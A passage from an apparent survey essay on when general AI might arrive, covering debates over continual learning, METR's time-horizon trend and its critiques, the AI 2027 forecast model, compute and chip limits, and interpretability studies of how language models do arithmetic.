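Another reader replied that the model could write an explanation of matrices suited to its own way of processing text. Its stored calculations for that passage would then partly substitute for changed weights, and reinforcement learning could train it to write better explanations. This reader agreed that current models are bad at such learning. Byrnes answered that the explanation would only be a better textbook, and that no textbook could teach a model eigenvectors within the calculations behind one token. Nobody has tested this by training a large model on data that contains no linear algebra. Doing so would be expensive, but the result would be strong evidence for one side or the other.

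The same reader also replied that models might automate AI research without being able to learn a whole new field, because AI research already has well-developed concepts and many improvements require little new understanding. This reply matters more for forecasts. Byrnes's argument is strongest for work in which new concepts build on one another for months or years. In the interview he said, for example, that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would expect to use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

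He also conceded there that the power of language models would have surprised him, and that he had been wrong to say they would plateau. He said chess engines haven't plateaued at chess either. He now claims only that language models will never match the human brain in certain respects, however much they improve in others. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much a model could do without the missing abilities.

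### The dispute over continual learning

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still expected AGI to take a decade or two, though by AGI he meant billions of humanlike intelligences that could copy and merge everything they learned.

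Some people think notes will be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory files and longer inputs will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at using them. As an example of how this can go wrong, it describes how the open model Kimi K2.5 always brought up an irrelevant note about apples in its memory, while Claude ignored it.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues instead that methods for changing the weights may be closer than people commonly assume. In February 2026, for example, the company Sakana AI published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for a language model. When a reader mentioned this method to Byrnes, he replied that it was not continual learning in his sense, which requires new ways of thinking as well as new information. The weights of released models still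 normally stay fixed, so whether Douglas was right depends on how satisfying one finds good notes as a substitute for changing the weights.

Each generation of models could also learn from the previous one's work. A reader of the interview imagined a million copies of one model each gathering a week of experience, which developers would use to train the next version. Byrnes objected that the model's mistakes would get into the weights and lead to further mistakes. A model that trains on a faithful sample of its own writing learns nothing, because it already predicts that writing as well as possible. If the sample favours the model's most likely words, the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Training therefore needs some way to separate true conclusions from false ones. A proof checker can do this in mathematics and an experiment can often do it in science, so the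 objection is most serious for work that has neither.

TsviBT does not think continual learning would be enough. *Views on when AGI comes* lists it, along with memory and self-play, among the things people say are all AGI needs. He answers that a working version of an idea is rarely its most powerful version. For example, AlphaZero and children both learn through self-play, but children's self-play is much richer than a game against a copy of oneself.

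### Reasoning horizons and world models

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expects language models to keep improving but does not think any known way of improving them leads to AGI. When companies began training models to reason, he expected the models to learn one compact method for thinking productively for as long as a problem required. Instead, each model seemed to have a fixed "reasoning horizon", which OpenAI had to extend with more training, as it did between its models o1 and o3. Ruthenis expects agents to follow the same pattern, with each extension taking steeply more computing power.

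If Ruthenis is right, models will still handle longer tasks with every generation, so a rising time horizon does not refute him. Better evidence against him would be a single model that kept making progress when given ten times as long to work, or training on one set of tasks that lengthened the time horizon on unrelated ones. One reader of his post expected training on a wide variety of tasks to lengthen the horizon on unrelated tasks. Ruthenis expected some transfer, but not enough. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that very long work is possible when a program can check it, but his doubts are mainly about work that a program can't check.

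Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models lack a proper world model because predicting the next word teaches them what people write about objects but not how objects behave. He proposes training on video and other sensory data. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves, so the system would predict an abstract summary of what happens next. It could then plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions. A household robot, for example, could predict that pulling the tablecloth would bring down the glasses without having to try it first.

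The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that LeCun still expects AGI to use deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Many language models now train on images as well as text, so LeCun's approach differs from theirs more in what the system predicts and how it plans than in its data. TsviBT's warning also applies to LeCun's approach, since a system that predicts simple scenes well may still be far from the world model a scientist uses.

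### How soon a new approach could arrive

Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models won't become AGI, but he argues that AGI could still be near. He estimates how soon a new advance might come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if a period has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 *T* is nine, and the chance of a successor reaches 25% after three more years and 50% after nine. The chance of an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, reaches 25% after about five years.

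The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the transformer's successor, so it supports wide uncertainty more than an early date. It also estimates the chance of any advance as big as the transformer, which may not be the advance AGI needs. If TsviBT is right that several ideas are missing, and each depends on the one before, finding the first by 2029 would not bring AGI by then.

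Alexander thinks the formula is, if anything, too cautious, because the number of AI researchers is growing faster than ever. Demski expects the opposite after about 2030, when companies can no longer increase their spending on computing so quickly. Like Bouchard's reader, Alexander thinks a new approach could develop faster than language models did, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up.

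Alexander argues that companies have little reason to risk money on anything else while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had until one succeeded. This assumes that the right proposal already exists. TsviBT calls a similar argument an accounting mistake, because confidence that somebody will find the missing ideas is not evidence that anybody already has them.

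In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that researchers will find another architecture that is as large an improvement as the transformer was, and advising them to use AI to look for it. Marcus takes this as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But saying that a better architecture exists does not imply that AGI requires one.

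Byrnes argued in 2025 that a much better approach could exist even though nobody had found it. He compared it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a million-dollar prize but which might still turn out to be simple. The example now weakens his case, because the first proof is enormous and a mathematician produced it by working with a language model. Byrnes had predicted that such models would help to find the next approach only in the way that ordinary research software does.

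### Why a later arrival could be more sudden

In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the next approach would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. Many people who expect language models to become AGI predict an earlier date. But Byrnes expects superintelligence within two years of the new approach doing anything impressive, and possibly within the same week.

These beliefs fit together because language models, by imitating human writing, became useful before they could do anything that people couldn't. Companies sold them, investors paid for larger ones, and the public watched them improve. A system that learned as a brain does would start with no knowledge, and hardly anyone would use it or pay for it until it could do something that language models can't. By then it would have learned language and much else on its own, and Byrnes can't think of anything that would stop it at that point but not earlier.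 He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to become far better than any human.

He guesses this last stretch would take at most about 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. He also thinks training would need less than a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations instead of 2 × 10²⁵. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that. Unlike most other accounts of a rapid rise, his doesn't rely on AI speeding up AI research.

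The first commenter on the post replies that a weaker version of the new approach would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models or run it on a huge cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody would have a less efficient system that automated large parts of AI research. The commenter also estimates that a Go program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power for strongly superhuman play as for skilled human play. Earlier chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range.

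Ruthenis also expects a sudden change, and wrote that by default everyone would die within a year of the breakthrough. One reader calculated that this would require about eight years' worth of progress in a single year, whereas the arrival of the transformer had changed the pace by less than a factor of two. Another pointed out that enthusiasts had made a small language model train fifteen times faster through 21 separate improvements. Byrnes replied to this kind of argument in a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1* that such long series of improvements come from language models' reliance on data and computing power and would not apply to a brain-like system. He may be right, but nobody has built such a system, so his answer rests on a theory of how the brain works. He also admits that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare.

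If Byrnes is right, there would be little warning. Developers might reach superintelligence while still testing the new approach, before releasing any product based on it. Byrnes expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass job losses, so a normal labour market would not be evidence that AGI was far away.

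## The case that general intelligence is a few years away

Byrnes expects AGI to come from an approach nobody has built yet. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the methods companies already use may be enough. In the organisation's article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, he argues that several sources of progress keep working and that their combined effect follows steady trends. If those trends continued for a few more years, they would produce AI that can do much of the work of AI research. AI would then speed up its own improvement and could quickly gain the abilities it still lacked.

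Todd very roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance that this will happen later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of any other outcome. He says these numbers can change by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

He puts little weight on lists of what models can't do, because such lists go out of date. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months GPT-3.5 could say fairly consistently what would happen to the object, and GPT-4 could do so easily. LeCun's wrong prediction is a reason to consider how fast models are improving as well as what they can't do now, though it doesn't show that every limit is temporary.

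### Four sources of progress

Developers have been increasing the computation used to train leading models more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. Together these give roughly a twelvefold annual gain in effective computation, or 250,000-fold in five years. Todd estimates that by about 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective computation of GPT-4, as big a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Pretraining has grown more slowly recently, which he attributes to companies finding even better uses for their chips.

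The main advance was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that most non-experts get wrong even with Google. In 2024 OpenAI applied this training to a similar model, and the result, o1, scored 70%, about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant field. Developers can also train the next model on the correct solutions this method produces.

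Part of this gain can't happen again, though. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 and now uses most of it, so from here it can grow only as fast as the total. For example, if its share rose from 1% to 50%, that was a fiftyfold increase, but raising it to 100% would only double it.

Models also do better when they think for longer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it used up to 100 times more computation per question. When OpenAI's models worked on one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026, they wrote more than 100 billion tokens, which Todd compares to a thousand years of human thought. A company can train a new model to immediately give the answers an older model reached slowly, then let the new model think for longer too.

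The fourth source is the software that turns a model into an agent, where small gains in reliability can have large effects. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. Raising per-step accuracy to 99% raises the completion rate to about 82%. Agents can therefore seem useless for years and then become useful within months.

Todd expects researchers to find at least one more source of progress by 2030, because they have found one every year or two so far and look for a new one when an old one weakens.

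The last step of the argument is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI is best at coding and mathematics, which make up a good part of that research. Todd thinks enough help from AI could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-1 with 200 times GPT-4's computation, then uses each model to help develop the next.

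The loop is weaker if AI speeds up only part of the work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so the researcher is less than twice as productive. Todd includes this point in what he considers the best case against his view.

### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters rely most on a trend from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program usually marks the results.

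METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which *p* is 0.8, is much shorter. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. On the curve through those two points, GPT-5 has about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

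A "time horizon" measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish much faster. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the human times are closer to what a new hire or freelancer would need than someone who already knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

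| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

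The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than in the original measurement because METR changed the tasks. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the enlarged set, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The change of tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so the trend depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

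The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, because an error that affects all horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. However, the growth rate could also be distorted if METR's best workers took the hardest tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

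Task length is also a better measure of difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress in those years probably looks faster on METR's chart than it was. This doesn't explain the rapid growth since then.

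METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November and included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

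### From a trend to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait for any longer horizon is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

If the current horizon is 2 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, or one year of work, the horizon has to grow 1,000-fold, which takes about ten doublings. That would take 40 months at four months per doubling, or 55 months at five and a half. The table gives the months needed for other targets and rates, starting from the same illustrative 2-hour horizon.

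| Doubling time | One work-month | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 23 | 36 | 42 |
| 4 months | 26 | 40 | 46 |
| 5.5 months | 35 | 55 | 64 |
| 7 months | 45 | 70 | 81 |

The choice of target affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this moves the forecast about six months earlier. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which in this example moves the date for reaching a three-year horizon about 17 months earlier.

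Both changes went into the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and updated in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group cited new measurements from METR and the sudden popularity of coding agents. It also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner. Its November 2026 forecasts are even earlier.

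Todd puts the 80% horizon at three hours in September 2026. If it doubles every four months, it would reach a work-year in late 2029. The date Kokotajlo forecast in April is more than a year earlier, partly because his model allows for AI speeding up research and for the doublings getting faster. Someone can therefore accept METR's trend and still reject his date.

The target is a guess, since nobody has seen an AI with a one-year horizon. METR (2026) points out that it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean, because all its tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually collaborate on work that lasts months. An AI with such a horizon might need a manager's feedback as often as a person does, or not at all.

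Forecasters can reply that even a bad guess about the required horizon changes the predicted date fairly little, because horizons grow by doubling. In the original *AI 2027* forecast, Nikola Jurkovic thought a horizon of six weeks would be enough for a superhuman coder, while Lifland thought a horizon of ten years would be needed. These estimates differ by a factor of 80, which is only about six doublings, or 25 months at the faster rate. The reply works only if an AI with a long enough horizon on METR's tasks could do the job. If the job depends on skills these tasks don't test, a longer horizon might never be enough.

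### The AI 2027 timelines model

The original *AI 2027* forecast combined two methods, one of which extended METR's trend. That method started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic each assigned roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. They then shortened the resulting timeline to account for AI's help with research.

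A computational physicist who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as titotal went through the model's code in 2025 and objected most strongly to the curve with shrinking doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. Endlessly many such steps add up to a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. A curve that starts at 15 minutes reaches ten years of work after about 37 months, and one that starts at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, reaches it only eight months later. When a Reddit user entered 15 nanoseconds into the full model, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

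The forecast depends so little on what AI can do now that it needs a good reason for its curve, and titotal thought the reasons given were weak. One was the recent speed-up, which would fit a switch to a faster constant rate just as well. Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that going from one-month to two-month projects takes less extra skill than going from one day to two. This sounds plausible for people, but titotal doubted it for language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The forecast also treated the starting horizon and the 10% as exactly known.

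Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He accepted parts of it but disagreed about method. A revised version of the model treated the 10% figure as uncertain. Lifland also agreed to drop an argument that the trend was steeper than it looked because companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. Titotal had pointed out that this would make the trend less steep, because if companies had held older models longer before release, the real intervals between models were longer than their release dates suggest.

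A better argument is that the trend must steepen eventually if AGI arrives at all. METR notes that an AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon, because it could do any task a person could, however long. Doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity. But this doesn't show that the trend will steepen before 2030.

The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached a time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Models reached three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), so the curve was too steep, but only by a matter of months. One of tdo's readers had thought GPT-5's 25 minutes counted strongly against the curve.

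### Whether the trend is an S-curve

The curve may instead flatten. An S-curve starts out like an exponential but slows after its midpoint, called the inflection point, and levels off at a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

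Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but the two groups minimised different errors. Ge and colleagues measured the error in the horizon itself, so a small percentage error on the newest model counts for more than an enormous one on GPT-2. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. At the time, METR put the best horizons in mid-2025 at a little under two hours, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours. The simple S-curve was already wrong in the month the paper appeared. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and even the low end of the confidence interval for its horizon, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

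Ge and colleagues also proposed a version that is harder to dismiss, in which a model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. The product can keep growing roughly exponentially as one technology levels off and another takes over, until the last one slows. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then fell below it. METR's November results don't show such a slowdown, but they are an imperfect test because the tasks changed.

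This is close to Todd's own account of past progress, in which reinforcement learning took over as pretraining slowed. Todd expects another technology to take over in time, whereas Ge and colleagues say only that this isn't guaranteed. They consider continued exponential growth plausible but wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that every exponential levels off eventually, but seldom just when someone is analysing it. For years forecasters predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and each year it continued. Without a detailed theory of what drives AI progress, he recommends Lindy's law, which estimates how much longer a trend will last from how long it has lasted so far. By this rule, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

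Alexander's default supports short timelines less than it seems to. By the same formula, a seven-year trend has about a two-in-three chance of lasting the 40 months in the example above. But the fast doublings began only in 2024, so that trend has slightly less than an even chance of lasting those 40 months. If it ended, progress might return to the older seven-month doubling rate or stop altogether, and the formula doesn't predict which.

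*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable curves that fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts. More data of the same kind may not show which one is right. Choosing between them requires evidence about the causes of progress.

### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can mark most of them. Companies train their models on similar work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Sceptics can therefore accept the trend but deny that it is strong evidence about how agents would perform in ordinary jobs, or in the parts of research that require judgement.

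The usual reply is that messy work follows the same trend from a lower starting point. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, though at very different levels. If AI is sixteen times worse at some kind of work but improves equally fast, it is four doublings behind, or 16 months at one doubling every four months. This argument depends on the growth rates being similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

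Results from November 2026 show that models are still far behind on messy work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees. These are single measurements, so they show how capable the models were but not how fast they were improving.

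Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google about their internal work to argue that the growth is also slower. He compared them with an extrapolation that converts scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's hours. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks.

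The gap shrinks to about fifteenfold, or 16 months of progress at the faster rate, if one uses the three hours that Todd gives for METR's own tasks in the same month. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the gap will widen, and dates based on METR's trend will be too early by a growing margin. But four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

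### Money, chips and researchers

Todd thinks the current rate of progress can't last much beyond 2030 unless AI helps to sustain it. Companies are already building data centres that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation by 2028. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars. AI companies could afford that if their revenue, about $100 billion a year in late 2026, kept tripling annually for four more years, to about $8 trillion. But revenue will grow that fast only if the models keep getting much better.

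Chips may be a tighter limit than money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced production to them. Once that share doubles, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by just over 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

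Electricity could also become scarce. By 2028 AI chips may use at least 4% of US electricity, so ten times as many chips would need 40% or more. Research has limits too, because each discovery makes the next one harder and companies can't keep multiplying their staff as OpenAI did when it grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025.

If only growth in computing power slowed, Todd expects two years' progress would take three to five years. If the number of researchers also stopped growing quickly, it might take five to seven. He concludes that either AI will become good enough between about 2028 and 2032 to overcome these limits, or progress will slow and the chance of AGI in any given year will fall.

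A slowdown would matter less if the horizon grew quickly beforehand. Suppose the 80% horizon was three hours in September 2026 and each doubling takes twice as long from the start of 2029. If the horizon doubles every four months until then, it would be more than two months of work at the end of 2028 and reach a year of work in mid-2030, less than a year later than without the slowdown. If it doubles every seven months, it would be 48 hours at the end of 2028 and reach a year of work in about 2035, a delay of about three years.

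## What has been found inside language models

Test results show what models can do but not how they do it. Interpretability researchers try to find out how by recording and changing the activity inside a model's neural network. They have analyzed a few simple abilities in detail, mainly arithmetic and keeping track of a situation, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether language models are collections of heuristics.

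A language model is a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer also has thousands of neurons, which respond to patterns in the list by adding to its numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

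### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models memorise sums or learn a method for doing them. The study covers four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights, mainly Llama 3 8B. Each number in the problems, including the answer, is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step, without writing out any working.

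To find the parts that matter, they swapped activity between problems. They gave the model "21 + 17 =" and saved its internal activity. Then they gave it "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component with the saved activity. If that component matters, the swap makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely. They measured the effect as

effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) ÷ P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) ÷ P\*(158)]

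where P is an answer's probability before the swap and P\* its probability afterwards. They averaged this over many problems for each component. The components with large effects form a circuit, the part of the network that does the task.

In a test of the circuit, replacing all activity outside it with its average over many arithmetic problems preserved 96% of the model's performance. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are needed. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation matter only for that operation.

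Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern. Some respond when one of the two numbers in the problem or the result lies in a certain range. Others respond when it is even or leaves a certain remainder after division, when its digits fit a template, or when the two numbers are equal. The researchers defined these types by eye. A program then compared the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems that fit each type, and assigned the neuron to a type if the overlap exceeded 60%. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

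One neuron in a language model raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of the correct answer, 158, and thirty other numbers. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, a third raises the scores of numbers below 165, and each of the three adds one point. Then 158 gains three points, and every other number gains at most two.

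| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Below 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 172 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 gets all three points, though no single neuron computes the exact answer. The first and third neurons depend only on the rough size of the two numbers, and the second depends only on their last digits. A real model adds up many more of these small contributions, which vary in strength.

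If the model works this way, disabling one type of neuron should mainly reduce accuracy on problems that fit its pattern. Without the neuron for results ending in 8, for example, 158 would tie with every other number from 150 to 164. Nikankin and colleagues disabled one type at a time and found that accuracy on matching problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. Other types still favoured the right answer, which limited the drop. When the researchers disabled neurons of all the types that matched a given problem, accuracy fell much further. In the model Pythia, disabling 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero.

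Saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training show that the model built up its rules gradually. The researchers found no sign that it started with another method or later switched to a better one. This supports the sceptics' premise that training adds rules, at least for arithmetic done in one step.

The study has two limits. People chose the types, so neurons that look like separate rules could belong to a more orderly mechanism that nobody looked for. The models also read 226 as one token, whereas column subtraction needs separate digits, so a model that reads each digit separately might learn a different method.

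### A helix and a clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something more orderly. They studied how two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, add numbers from 0 to 99.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent each number as a position on a line and on several circles. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, just as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. share one on a clock face. The other circles have periods of 2, 5 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The description of a number *a* has nine parts: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the four periods *T*.

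On such circles, adding numbers means adding angles, which is why the procedure is called the Clock. To add 47 and 38 on the circle with period 10, the model would add angles of 252° and 288°. The total is 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, angles of 169.2° and 136.8° add up to 306°, the position of 85.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's representation of a number with their nine-part version, which had about 86% of the original's effect on the correct answer's score. But they could not isolate the central step, which combines the two helices, and they say the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use together. GPT-J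 got 80.5% of the sums right and Pythia 77.2%, so these models do not carry out any general method reliably.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. The most important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically, with the same four periods as the helix. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could count as a heuristic in one study and as part of the Clock in the other. Rules that share a regular representation of numbers are more organized than the word "bag" suggests. Still, neither study found a method that works for numbers of any length.

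### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If a model's rules are tied to particular kinds of text, it should use different neurons when the same sum appears in a different form. Form clearly affects how well models do. Llama 3 8B got 75% of a set of multiplication problems right in symbols, 65% as word problems and 97% as Python code, according to Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*

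Researchers identified the important neurons separately for each of three forms of arithmetic problem and found a small group common to all three. They then took problems that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

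Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit. The sharing is good evidence against separate rules for each kind of text. The corrections are weaker evidence about what went wrong. The copied activity came from a successful attempt at the same sum, so it may have carried the answer across. The shared neurons also did not always play the same role. On average, only 31% had exactly the same types in all three forms, though the types overlapped a good deal.

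*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* reports that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, is less consistent and uses substantially different methods for closely related arithmetic problems with two numbers.

### Addition in a commercial model

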